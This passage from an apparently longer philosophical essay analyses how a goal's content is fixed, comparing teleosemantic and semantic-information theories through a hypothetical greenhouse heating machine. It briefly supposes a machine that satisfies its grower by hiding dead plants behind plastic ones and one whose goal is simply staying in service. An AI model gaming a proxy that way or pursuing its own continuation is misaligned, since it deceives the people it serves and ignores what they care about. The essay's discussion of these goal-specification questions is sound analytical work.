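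We can't tell which effect is the goal by adding up the benefits. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez imagines a creature that eats anything orange and round, which is usually a peach. He shows that its detector brings the same average benefit whether we call it a detector of peaches or of orange, round things, because regrouping the same events can't change their total. In the greenhouse, suppose the thermometer reads 18 °C on 100 nights. On 90 of them the air is warm and the plants gain 10 points. On the other 10, a lamp has warmed only the thermometer's bulb, and the plants lose 20 points from the cold. The average benefit is 7 points whether we count 100 successes at getting the right reading or 90 successes and 10 failures at warming the air.

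### Ice cream and descendants

The chain of effects for human desires ends with passing on genes, yet people want warmth, sex and ice cream. Papineau explains this by how human decision-making works. Our ancestors evolved a set of short-term desires whose satisfaction usually went along with having descendants. Natural selection might instead have produced "super-rational" beings who judged every action only by whether it helped pass on their genes, but this would probably have overtaxed our ancestors' brains.

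His evidence is that people keep eating chocolate after they learn that it only makes them fat and doesn't help them reproduce. He also suggests that evolution sometimes works around our desires. People may tend to believe that they won't be hurt in a fight because the belief gets them to take part when their desire to avoid injury would keep them away. If all their desires already aimed at passing on genes, this workaround would be unnecessary.

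To apply this to the greenhouse, we need to know which link in the chain the machine uses to choose its actions. Suppose the plants catch a blight that spreads faster in warm air. A simple thermostat would keep heating, so its goal must be an earlier link than living plants. This answer is sensible, but it uses the history of selection only to list the candidate goals. Which candidate is the machine's goal depends on how it makes decisions. The answer also depends on the limits of the machine's intelligence. A machine that could trace the whole chain might resemble Papineau's super-rational beings, whose aim is the last link, though his argument leaves open whether a clever machine would be like this.

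In later work, Papineau takes the rule he borrows from Neander for the frog and applies it to desires too. Under this rule, only the most immediate effect a part is supposed to have counts. Thirst has therefore fulfilled its function once it gets water into the body, whether or not the water does any good.

By this rule, the greenhouse machine has done its job if the tomatoes die of blight in warm air, so its goal comes before link 3. But suppose the heater's fuse blows. The control state sent its signal as it should, and the fault lies with the fuse. Taken strictly, the rule then makes the goal just sending a signal to the heater, which comes earlier than anything on the list. The rule makes warm air the goal only if we treat the thermometer, control state and heater as one part of the greenhouse. Papineau seems to do something like this with thirst, which can't get water into anybody without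 the muscles that lift the glass. This is a natural way to divide up the greenhouse, but the rule doesn't require it.

### Rules based on feedback

Papineau discusses two other ways to say what satisfies a desire. One, which he traces to Bertrand Russell, is that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. In the greenhouse, the demand for heat stops when the thermometer reads 18 °C, so on this view the goal would be that reading, and a lamp beside the thermometer's bulb would satisfy it completely. Papineau objects that eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and that people sometimes stop wanting what they can't have.

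The other suggestion, from Dretske, is that when a desire leads to some behaviour and the result makes that behaviour more likely next time, the desire is for that result. Papineau replies that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, yet has never come to want visits to the shop for their own sake. People can choose a means by thinking about it, so success needn't reinforce the means. This is a good objection to Dretske's rule as an account of human desire, but it has much less force when the rule is applied to a machine that learns only by reinforcement.

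For such a machine, the goal depends on what the feedback responds to. If the grower inspects the plants and rewards the machine when they look healthy, the rule points to healthy-looking plants. If an automatic circuit rewards the machine whenever the thermometer reads 18 °C, the rule points to the reading. Shea similarly says that an explanation based on learning can stop at the outcome that was rewarding. If people learn to press a key because it earns them money, we needn't explain why money is rewarding. He also accepts that if a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, pressing the lever is a task function of the rat, even though it does nothing to keep the rat alive.

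### Rules based on benefit

Millikan looks further along the chain, to whatever explains how a mechanism benefited its users in the past. Paul Pietroski's objection, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because the climb takes them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

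Common sense suggests that the kimu want to see red. On Millikan's theory, their inner state is about getting away from snorf, because only that helped them survive, and she accepts this result. Pietroski points out that the kimu would eagerly run towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf.

A lamp beside the thermometer works like that red flag. It makes the reading too high, so the machine turns off the heater and the plants freeze. If the goal was the reading, the machine has achieved it, but if the goal was whatever made earlier copies useful to the grower, the machine has failed badly. Millikan's approach favours the second description, but it doesn't clearly make the goal warm air rather than living plants, because warm air was useful only when it kept the plants alive.

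She does have a way to limit how much goes into the content. According to Artiga, it is to use the least detailed explanation of how the mechanism has performed its function. An explanation of how a heart circulates blood has to include the vessels and the electrical impulses that make it beat, but it can leave out gravity. In the greenhouse, this would exclude background conditions such as the strength of the glass, but not the living plants, because the least detailed explanation of why the grower kept the control state would include them.

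Neander's rule about means and ends goes even further along the chain if we apply it to goals. She offers it only for perception, where it implies that a state is about the distant object rather than the light from it. By analogy, the machine controls the reading as a means of warming the air, so its goal is warm air. But selection also favoured warming the air as a means of keeping the plants alive, and keeping the plants alive as a means of satisfying the grower, which in turn kept the machine in service. What the animal can detect limits how far the rule goes in perception, but nothing similar limits it here, because all five links are effects of the control state. The rule therefore continues to link 5, the machine staying in service.

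### Shea's reason for leaving out the last link

When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it will reach again. Shea counts only getting the grape as a task function, because only that contributes directly. He also rejects contents too far along the causal chain, such as "something that will promote fitness" for the frog's state. For Shea, this only restates that catching the thing helped the frog to survive and reproduce, whereas being nutritious explains how it helped.

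The same reasoning excludes link 5, the last link. "The machine stayed in service" is what we are trying to explain, so it can't also be the effect that explains it. This reason is better than Papineau's because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is.

Shea's requirement that explanations be unmediated also excludes link 1. The thermometer reading helps explain why the plants lived, but only because it usually went along with warm air. Likewise, a pattern of light on the frog's retina explains how the frog catches flies, but only because the pattern goes along with a fly.

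That leaves warm air, living plants and a satisfied grower, and Shea's two conditions favour different answers. Robustness favours warm air, because the machine adjusts the heating to frost, wind and open vents but does nothing about blight, drought or the grower's mood. The plants' survival, though, contributed more directly to the grower's decision to keep the control state, just as the grape contributed more directly than the movement of the arm. Robustness comes in degrees, so it isn't obvious which condition should take priority.

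Shea expects some indeterminacy in simple systems and doesn't think it matters. He leaves open, for example, whether the frog's state is about flies or about flying, nutritious objects. But such indeterminacy matters for the greenhouse machine, because a blight that thrives in warm air would force a choice between keeping the air warm and keeping the plants alive.

### What goes wrong at each end

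Martínez names two ways a theory of descriptive content can go wrong. In the "input problem", the theory says a representation is about the nearest stimulus, such as a shadow on the retina. In the "output problem", it says a peach detector is about whatever is good for the creature, rather than about peaches. A theory of what goals are about can go wrong in the same two ways.

If a goal's content stops at too early an effect, the goal is a proxy, a stand-in for what the designers wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes how this usually happens in AI. The designer's true reward function $r^*$, which scores outcomes by how good they are, is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation $\hat{r}$. In the greenhouse, the proxy comes from interpreting the control state with a rule that stops at the thermometer reading, not from an approximation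 that someone wrote down.

Choosing a later effect in the chain as the goal solves this problem but creates others. A machine whose goal is warm air would keep heating a greenhouse full of dead plants. One whose goal is living plants would have a reason to deal with the blight, but it might grow them in ways the grower hates. If the goal is a satisfied grower, the machine could succeed by hiding dead plants behind plastic ones. If the goal is the last link, that the machine keeps running, it includes nothing the grower cares about, because the machine could achieve it in an abandoned greenhouse.

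A designer can stop the chain of effects at any point by deciding what the machine is for. Shea describes a robot built to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. Its task function plainly isn't to keep itself going. But Shea doesn't base meaning on design, because design depends on what the designer has in mind, which in the original greenhouse was caloric.

The grower can also influence the content by changing how they select the machines. Shea makes a similar point about the sense of number in animals. When experimenters reward animals for choosing the larger of two collections, using many kinds of objects, number explains what the animals learn, rather than another property such as total surface area. The grower could put lamps beside some of the thermometers and keep only the control states that still warmed the air, perhaps with the help of a second sensor. The reading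 on the original thermometer would then no longer explain why those control states survived. Adding winters with blight could separate warm air from living plants in the same way. But this method can't easily separate a satisfied grower from a machine that stays in service, because the grower selects machines by keeping the ones that satisfy.

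## How staying in existence can define meaning

Shea leaves out the last effect in the greenhouse chain, that the machine stays in service. Another family of theories starts from that effect and holds that information means something to a system if the system needs that information to stay in existence, regardless of how the system came to exist.

A bacterium that feeds on sugar senses changes in the sugar concentration around it and keeps swimming straight while the concentration rises. Its inner chemistry may also correlate with the time of day or the material of the dish. Those correlations have no meaning for the bacterium if it would live just as long without them.

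### Systems that make their own parts

In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, for the way a system maintains itself by making its own parts. The standard example is a living cell, whose chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together.

Philosophers of biology later built a theory of function on this idea. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, derive a part's function from the way a living system is organised now. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, explains the theory by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process changes matter or energy, and a constraint directs a process while staying much the same itself, as the heart directs the flow of blood. In a living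 body, every constraint depends on another and has others that depend on it, an arrangement called closure. For example, the heart sends the lungs the blood they need to stay alive, and the lungs load that blood with the oxygen the heart needs. A part has a function if it helps maintain an organisation that has closure and that maintains the part in return.

The organisational theory also says that the heart's function is to pump and not to thump, because only pumping helps keep the organism alive. It disagrees with the selection theory about a goat that is born with two legs and survives. If functions come from selection, the goat is defective, because selection favoured goats with four legs. On Cuciniello's reading of the organisational theory, the goat is on a par with any other as long as its parts keep it alive.

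Because the theory drops the history, it has trouble with diseased hearts that can't pump, as Wright's formula does, and Cuciniello grants that its treatment of the norms involved is contentious. The theory also has trouble with reproductive organs, since an animal can live without them. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, let the organisation extend over more than one generation, but critics reply that this makes the theory historical again.

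On a strict reading, no part of the greenhouse machine has a function within the machine's own organisation, because its heater doesn't maintain its thermometer and neither makes spare parts for the other. The grower does all of that. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) similarly argues that nothing is relevant to a system unless the system sets its own goals, that such goals come from the way living things manufacture themselves, and that agency is therefore not a kind of computation. A theory that requires a system to manufacture itself is little use to anyone who wants to give a present-day machine a goal.

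### Two complaints about selection

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, then at the Santa Fe Institute, proposed a theory that applies to any physical system, including rocks. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), they define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that the system needs, as a matter of cause and effect, to keep existing. They contrast it with syntactic information, which is any statistical correlation between two things, whether or not it matters to either.

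One of their two complaints about teleosemantics is that it covers only systems that undergo natural selection, which leaves out non-living things, the simple precursors of cells, and organisms designed from scratch. This is fair to the version they describe but less fair to Papineau, Garson or Shea, who also accept other kinds of selection, such as learning.

Their other complaint is that teleosemantics makes meaning depend on the past. They want it to depend only on how a system and its surroundings behave. This is more a different aim than an objection, but it does allow a simple account of Swampman, Davidson's imagined double. He would use what he sees to find food and avoid traffic, so his inner states would mean something from the moment he left the swamp.

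Kolchinsky and Wolpert also reject the usual approach in economics and statistics, where a researcher assigns a goal to a system, such as profit for a trader, and then measures the information that helps achieve it. They object that this information has meaning for the researcher, not for the system.

### The value of information

The theory divides the world into a system $X$ and its environment $Y$. Their states at time 0 have a joint probability distribution $p(x_0, y_0)$, which we can picture as a large collection of similar cases, such as many birds in many forests. For a one-off case like Swampman, someone must decide which other cases count as similar. The system and environment then affect each other until a later time $\tau$.

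Next we need a viability function, a number for how far the system is still in existence at time $\tau$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

$$V(p_{X_\tau}) = \sum_{x} p_{X_\tau}(x)\,\log_2 p_{X_\tau}(x)$$

$V$ is the negative of Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how widely the cases spread over the system's possible states. If the system is certain to be in one state, $V$ is 0. If it is equally likely to be in any of eight states, $V$ is −3.

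Living things have to stay within a very small set of states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that for every arrangement of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms that makes a living cell, there are about $2^{46,000,000}$ that don't. If a collection of bacteria has high entropy, meaning that it is spread over a large share of the possible arrangements, almost all of the bacteria must be dead. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system is in the right state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so entropy would hardly change if one turned into the other.

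To find out whether a system's information matters, we scramble it. A full scrambling replaces the real starting distribution with one in which the system and environment are independent:

$$p(x_0, y_0) \;\rightarrow\; p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$$

In the collection of birds, this means reassigning the birds to forests at random. Every bird keeps its memories and every forest keeps its food, but they no longer match. We then let both versions run until time $\tau$ and compare them. The difference is the value of the information:

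$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat p^{\,\text{full}}_{X_\tau})$$

where $\hat p^{\,\text{full}}$ is the scrambled version. Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply this informally to three systems:

- Rocks in fields, over one year. If we swap the rocks between fields, they turn to dust no faster than before, so the value is close to zero.
- Hurricanes over the Caribbean in summer, over one hour. A hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a constant flow of energy from warm water to cold air. But if we move it to another patch of warm ocean under cold air, it does about as well, so the value is again low.
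- Birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where, over one year. In a strange forest they can't find their food and are more likely to die, so the value is high.

The result for the hurricane depends on which surroundings we include. If we included deserts as well as oceans, scrambling would put some hurricanes over deserts, and their correlation with warm water would then affect whether they last.

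The value of information can also be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that senses where the food is and swims away from it. It has as much information as a normal bacterium but would live longer without it. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) study a simple task with a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator. They prove that a controller needs some information to succeed, but that two controllers with identical information measures can have opposite outcomes. So we can't determine from a count of bits whether a system is doing well.

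### One meaningful bit in 1,001

Full scrambling shows that a bird's information matters, but not which part of it matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the problem with a system whose food is equally likely to be in either of two places. The system has the one bit of information needed to identify the place, plus 1,000 bits about other features of its environment that make no difference to its viability. Full scrambling destroys all 1,001 bits.

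The solution is to scramble only some of the information. A function $\phi$ sorts the states of the environment into groups, and the system can no longer tell apart the states within a group:

$$\hat p^{\,\phi}(x_0 \mid y_0) = p(x_0 \mid \phi(y_0))$$

If every state has a group of its own, nothing changes. If all the states are in one group, we are back to full scrambling. Between these extremes, we look for the grouping that destroys the most information without changing the system's viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this the optimal intervention. The information that it leaves is the amount of semantic information:

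$$\mathcal{S} = \min_{\phi}\; I_{\hat p^{\phi}}(X_0; Y_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\hat p^{\,\phi}_{X_\tau}) = V(p_{X_\tau})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the same measure used for Demski's map and territory. In the example, the best grouping has two groups, one for each location of the food. This grouping keeps one bit and destroys the other 1,000, so only about 0.1% of the system's information is meaningful to it.

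A single bit can still greatly increase the energy a system obtains. In another of their examples, the food is a hamburger with a million joules of energy. By the laws of thermodynamics, acquiring one bit of information about its location takes at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of work, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A system that has to guess goes to the wrong place half the time and so loses half a million joules on average.

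### What a state is about

The optimal intervention also defines a content for each state of the system. The content of state $x_0$ is $\hat p^{\,\text{opt}}(y_0 \mid x_0)$, the probability of each environment state $y_0$ given $x_0$ after the intervention has scrambled everything meaningless.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert worked this out for a simulated agent in a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and can eat anything up to one place away. This knowledge is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits, but only about 1.37 of these are semantic. If the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it at once, so it doesn't need to tell those places apart.

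Suppose the agent's inner state has place 4 as its target. The state occurs only when there is food in place 4, but its content is that the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, with a probability of one third each. In other words, it means "food within reach". The theory derives this content from what keeps the agent in existence rather than from any label given to the state, so it is an attractive way to ground meaning outside a particular world-model.

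Defining meaning by what keeps an agent in existence doesn't always give one answer. If an agent knows about two equally good sources of food and has time to reach only one, we can scramble its knowledge of either source without harming the agent, but scrambling both would harm it. There are then two optimal interventions, and the same state has a different content under each. Kolchinsky and Wolpert take this as a sign that the agent's information is redundant, which is reasonable for food, but a goal with two contents would fail the test of determinacy.

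For Kolchinsky and Wolpert, information misrepresents the world when its value is negative, as it is for the mutant bacterium. This is a weaker notion of error than Millikan's or Papineau's. Suppose that clouds cause nine out of ten of a nervous monkey's alarms and eagles cause the tenth. The monkey would live just as long if it couldn't tell clouds from clear sky, so the optimal intervention groups the two together. The alarm then means a one-in-ten chance of an eagle, and a cloud doesn't make that false. Papineau can say that a particular alarm was wrong, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert can say only whether the monkey's whole pattern of alarms helps or harms it.

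A more serious gap, for anyone interested in goals, is that all of this content describes what the environment is like, not what the system is supposed to bring about. In the greenhouse, the thermometer register varies with the air and can carry information about it. The control state that contains the figure of 18 °C is the same in every machine all winter, so it has no mutual information with anything and therefore no content under the theory. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do call self-maintenance an intrinsic goal of autonomous agents, but every such agent has this same goal, and no particular inner state has it as its content. They mention that a similar method could measure information flowing from the system to its environment, but leave this for later work. Such a measure might be a better starting point for a theory of goals.

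### A forager with a noisy sensor

The birds start with their information, whereas a bacterium picks it up as it goes along. For such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, which is how much the environment's present state tells us about the system's next state once we know the system's present state:

$$\mathcal{T}(Y_t \to X_{t+1}) = I(Y_t; X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$$

The method is much the same, except that it scrambles the system's responses to its environment at every step and leaves the starting conditions unchanged.

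Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried this on a simulated forager. The forager moves across a square at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. When it comes within four units of food, it heads straight for the food until it is within one unit, where it can eat. Each meal refills a tenth of its tank. It starts with half a tank and dies when the tank is empty. The researchers used its expected lifetime as the measure of viability.

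They scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor. At a noise level $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the forager's direction is off by a random angle of up to $180\eta$ degrees either way. The sensor then delivers $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits each time it detects food, which falls to zero when the direction is completely random. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

A little noise made almost no difference. With good sensors, the foragers lived for about 750 time steps on average, or 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. Beyond a certain noise level, their lifetimes fell sharply. By the researchers' formula, a forager with a useless sensor lives for only about 0.8 of a full tank at the speed they used in their main runs. They call the point where the fall begins the semantic threshold, and it comes at

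$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\sin^{-1}\frac{r}{R}$$

where $r$ is the distance at which the forager can eat and $R$ is the range of its sensor. With $r = 1$ and $R = 4$, the threshold is a noise level of about 0.08, which is an error of up to 14.5 degrees and about 3.6 bits per detection. The threshold stayed in the same place when they changed the forager's speed, gave it other ways of wandering in search of food, or used the median lifetime instead of the mean.

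This follows from the formula, since at a distance of four units an error of 14.5 degrees makes the forager pass exactly one unit from the food, just close enough to eat it. With any larger error it sometimes misses. The threshold comes from geometry, so we could have found it without any theory of meaning. The theory adds a way to convert the threshold into a number of bits that we can compare with other systems.

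The results also show that the 2018 definition is too strict. Below the noise threshold, the forager always gets its food, but it takes a slightly longer route, so its lifetime is very slightly shorter. The definition allows no loss of viability, so taken literally, it would count every bit of the sensor's precision as meaningful, and a perfect sensor delivers infinitely many bits. To get 3.6 bits, we have to ignore these small losses.

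### Later tests

In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) build this tolerance into the definition. They also criticise the forager as too simple, partly because it always knows where the nearest food is. They instead simulate a bacterium on a grid of 100 squares, with a nutrient source that keeps moving. The bacterium counts the nutrients on its own square and the squares around it, up to nine. If the count holds steady or rises, it keeps going, and if the count falls or is zero, it moves at random. Without food, it starves in 20 steps.

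The researchers scrambled the information by capping the count. A bacterium with a cap of three, for example, can't tell three nutrients from nine. Viability was the share of 20,000 simulated bacteria still alive after 200 steps, and the researchers allowed a loss of up to 10%. When the source produced one nutrient per step, a cap of three was enough to stay within that limit. With two or three nutrients per step, the bacterium needed a cap of four, because a sensor with a low cap is more often at its maximum when food is plentiful, and at its maximum it can't detect differences. How much of a bacterium's information is meaningful therefore depends on where it lives, as the theory predicts, and also on the 10% limit, which the researchers chose.

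Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, applied the theory to a model planet where black and white daisies regulate the temperature by absorbing or reflecting sunlight. They left out the scrambling, because trying every possible intervention takes too much computing power for all but the smallest systems. They measured how closely the daisies and the climate correlate as the star gets brighter, but not which of those correlations the daisies need, so the study doesn't really test the theory.

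An overview of the field by Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, also reports thresholds in a model of linked oscillators. It describes laboratory experiments with synthetic cells and self-copying molecules, but these were still proposals. The evidence so far comes from simulations in which the researchers set all the rules. In these simulations, a system can lose a lot of information before its survival suffers. That the information a system needs for survival is the information that means something to it is a definition, so the simulations can't show it to be true.

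### Who chooses what counts as existing

Kolchinsky and Wolpert objected to theories in which a researcher assigns the goal. They concede that their own viability function is also "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They defend it in three ways:

1. A viability function has to make sense for any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, while a utility function usually fits one situation.
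2. Almost any agent that pursues a goal over time has to keep existing to achieve it. A good viability function therefore captures the part that nearly all utility functions share.
3. It may be possible to work out the viability function from the way the system and its environment behave, for example from the states they tend to settle into.

The first reply isn't convincing, because a quantity can be defined for every system without being the purpose of any. Every physical system has a mass, but nobody thinks that information is meaningful because it helps a system keep its mass. The second reply has a milder version of the same weakness. An agent needs energy for almost any goal, just as it needs to stay in existence, but something useful for every goal needn't be what any of them is about. Shea's robot, which finds a power source in order to blow itself up, has to stay in existence only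 until it reaches the power source.

The third reply is the best. The forager can't recover once its tank is empty, so the simulation's rules define a state that looks like death, and an outside observer could find that state without being told. Later papers describe viability as if this were already true in general. Sowinski and colleagues call it "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues write that it emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment rather than being imposed from outside. Kolchinsky is an author of both papers.

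In practice, researchers still choose how to measure staying in existence. They have used the expected lifetime of a forager, the share of bacteria still alive, and the area that daisies cover. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses the probability that a system is in a set of viable states, which someone first has to specify. Synthetic cells aren't alive yet, so *Exploring Information and Communication Theories for Synthetic Cell Research* (2022) proposes to replace existence with performing operations that matter to the observer. These are sensible choices, but the last one gives up the claim that meaning belongs to the system. Bartlett's *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) offers a measure of semantic information in which viability has no primary role. This avoids the choice, but it also seems to give up the standard for which information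 matters to the system.

In the greenhouse, whether a state means anything can depend on how we define viability. Suppose we define it as the probability that the machine is in service after a year, and that each spring the grower removes any machine whose plants have died. If we scramble the match between the thermometer register and the air temperature, the machine heats at the wrong times, the plants die, and the grower removes the machine. Scrambling therefore lowers viability, so the register carries semantic information about how warm the air is.

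The original theory defines viability as negative entropy. By that measure, the answer is probably the same if the grower burns the failed machines, since ash can take many more forms than a machine can. But if the grower shelves them, their memories stay intact, and their entropy may even be lower than that of a working machine, whose registers keep changing. Knowing the temperature is then worth nothing to the machine, or even harms it.

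Meaning also depends on the timescale, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest should be between a tenth of a second and a hundred years for humans. Over a single night, the register has no meaning under either choice of viability, because the grower won't look until spring. If the grower decides to replace every machine in spring whatever happens to the plants, the register no longer affects whether the machine is in service after a year, so it loses its meaning by that measure too. It would keep its selected function, which depends only on what happened in earlier winters.

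## When function-based meaning survives new concepts and when it fails

When the greenhouse machine replaces caloric with molecules, a register that used to hold an amount of fluid now holds the average energy of the molecules in the air. But its value still goes up when the air gets warmer, and it still controls the heater. If meaning depends on function, the register should still be about the warmth of the air, and we can prove this for the simplest kind of change.

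### Renaming the inner states

Suppose an upgrade gives every inner state $x$ a new name $f(x)$ and never gives two states the same name. The system is now in state $f(x)$ exactly when it would have been in state $x$, so the new state has the old state's probabilities. Every term in the sum for mutual information keeps its value:

$$I(f(X);Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=I(X;Y)$$

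Renaming the states also leaves entropy the same, because entropy depends only on their probabilities. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as negative entropy, so viability doesn't change either. They find the content of an inner state by sorting the environment's states into groups. Renaming the system's states doesn't affect those groups, so $f(x)$ has the same content as $x$.

The proof's one condition is that if the old system would have gone from $x$ to $x'$, the new one must go from $f(x)$ to $f(x')$ in the same surroundings, because viability depends on what the system does next. So whatever reads the states must change along with them.

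Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example of food that is equally likely to be in either of two places shows why this matters. Suppose the system has time to visit only one place and normally uses one inner state for food on the left and another for food on the right.

| Code | Information about the food | Finds food with the old reader | Finds food with a matching reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
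| Renamed (the two states swapped) | 1 bit | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 90% | 90% |
| Merged (one state for both places) | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |

The figure of 0.53 is $1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1$. Errors also change the content of each state to a 90% chance of food in one place and a 10% chance in the other.

A system with swapped states and an old reader has complete information about the food but never finds it, so it would do better by guessing. The two families of theories assign different meanings to its states. For Kolchinsky and Wolpert, a state that occurs only when the food is on the left means "food on the left", even if it sends the system to the right. For Papineau, the same state means "food on the right", because going right succeeds when the food is there, and so the state is false every time. Papineau's answer seems better here, because the upgrade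 has introduced a mistake and his theory identifies which states are mistaken.

Selection-based theories need an extra step, because the renamed register was not tested in any past winter. Millikan could say that the upgrade copied it from a register that had been kept because it worked, which seems fair if the copy does what the original did.

New ontologies usually do more than rename things, and they often reveal that one old state was really two. If the two new states are equally common and occur in the same surroundings, telling them apart gives no extra information about the food, so the mutual information and the content stay the same. But the entropy may rise by as much as one bit because the description is finer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's remedy is to add the entropy within each coarse state, so that both descriptions give the same total. They also assume a finite number of states.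 With continuous quantities, even changing units can change the entropy. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds about 0.85 bits to the entropy of a temperature.

The main advantage of defining goals by function is that the old and new models don't have to resemble each other. Nobody has to decide what in the molecular model corresponds to caloric, as long as the thermometer still drives the register and the register still drives the heater. Handling a mere change of labels would be less impressive, because de Blanc's method of matching one model to another does that too. He admits that this case may seem irrelevant, since an agent has no reason to adopt a model that differs from its old one only in its labels.

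### Air and leaves

Suppose the old heater blew warm air, and the tomato leaves were always the same temperature as the air around them. The grower then installs an infrared lamp that heats the leaves directly while the air stays cold. The machine's new model treats the two temperatures as separate. Which one should the machine keep at 18 °C?

We can't answer this from the record of past winters. Every night, the air and the leaves were either both warm or both cold, so any score we work out for keeping the air warm is also the score for keeping the leaves warm. In Martínez's peach detector example, two descriptions had the same average benefit, but here the two descriptions agree on every night.

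Semantic information has the same gap. To preserve viability, we have to distinguish nights when the air and leaves are both warm from nights when both are cold. But a night with warm air and cold leaves has never happened, so we can put it in either group without affecting viability. The semantic content therefore doesn't determine how to classify that night.

Jerry Fodor made this a general objection to teleosemantics. If all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies, a frog does equally well by snapping at either. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes as well as correlations. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) explains this with a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober described. Balls fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, and only the smallest balls, which all happen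 to be red, reach the bottom. The toy has selected red balls, but it selected them *for* being small, because a large red ball would have got stuck and a small blue one would have reached the bottom.

Fodor answers that some properties necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if two properties have exactly the same causal powers, they are arguably one property. If their powers differ, they can affect selection differently, even if they always occur together.

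Sober's test does settle some cases in the greenhouse. The old heater always hummed while it warmed the plants, but the plants would have died if it had hummed without giving warmth. A machine with a silent heater therefore has no reason to make a noise.

The test also seems to settle the question about the leaves. Frost harms a plant by damaging its tissue, so warming the air would have been useless if the leaves stayed cold, and cold air would probably have been fine as long as the leaves were warm. Reaching this answer requires some plant physiology as well as the record, but there is no reason to forbid using it.

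However, the test also supports a much more general meaning. Artiga reports this objection from the philosophers Goode and Griffiths. If flies hadn't improved the frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. By this reasoning, the frog's state means "fitness-enhancing thing", and so does every other state that evolved to represent something. In the greenhouse, the control state would not have been kept, even with warm leaves, if the grower had been unhappy with the plants. The test therefore implies that the state means "whatever gets the control state kept".

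Goode and Griffiths think the test works only for properties at the same level, such as redness and smallness, and not for redness and being coloured. Artiga replies that this can't be why the test fails. Nothing can be red without being coloured, but a polar bear's coat can be warm without improving the bear's fitness, so warmth and improving fitness do compete. He still rejects using Sober's test to determine content. I expect most engineers would conclude only that the test is good at removing side effects like the hum but can't choose between several real causes.

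Goode and Griffiths suggest that the frog's state has different contents for different sciences, such as flies for ecology and moving dots for neuroanatomy. Artiga objects that the content would then depend on the observer's interests. For a machine's goal, this dependence would bring back the original problem, because somebody would have to choose the description.

### Choosing the property that explains the others

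Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives a more developed reply. It starts with all the properties that explain how a state helped in the past, and takes the state to represent the one that best explains why the others occur together. For example, dragonflies have neurons that fire at small moving targets and guide them to their prey. If they ate only mosquitoes, the candidates would include "mosquito", "small", "flying" and "nutritious". Being a mosquito explains why something is small, flies and is nutritious, but being small explains none of the other properties, so on this account the neurons represent a mosquito.

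The rule works well for some changes of ontology. Honeybees collect water to cool their nests, and they rely on it being a liquid and evaporating. Water has both properties because it is H₂O, so for Artiga the bee's state is about H₂O, even though bees have no concept of H₂O. A state can therefore be about something that only a later theory describes correctly.

The rule works less well for goals. Artiga judges an explanation partly by how many of the other properties it explains. Warm air explains the warm leaves and the living plants, warm leaves explain only the living plants, and living plants explain neither. The rule therefore selects warm air, whereas Sober's test selected the leaves or something even later in the chain. If we add "the heater is running" to the list, the rule selects that instead, because it explains all three. In perception, the property that explains the others is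 usually something in the world that causes the appearances. But a goal's effects spread outwards from the machine, so the property that explains the others is the one closest to the machine. Artiga does say that desires may need a different treatment.

The rule can also fail to select a single content. Real dragonflies eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes, and none of these explains the others, so Artiga accepts the content "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper" and so on. This is harmless in a dragonfly, but a machine whose goal was "warm air or warm leaves" could meet it by warming whichever was easier, and might let the leaves freeze.

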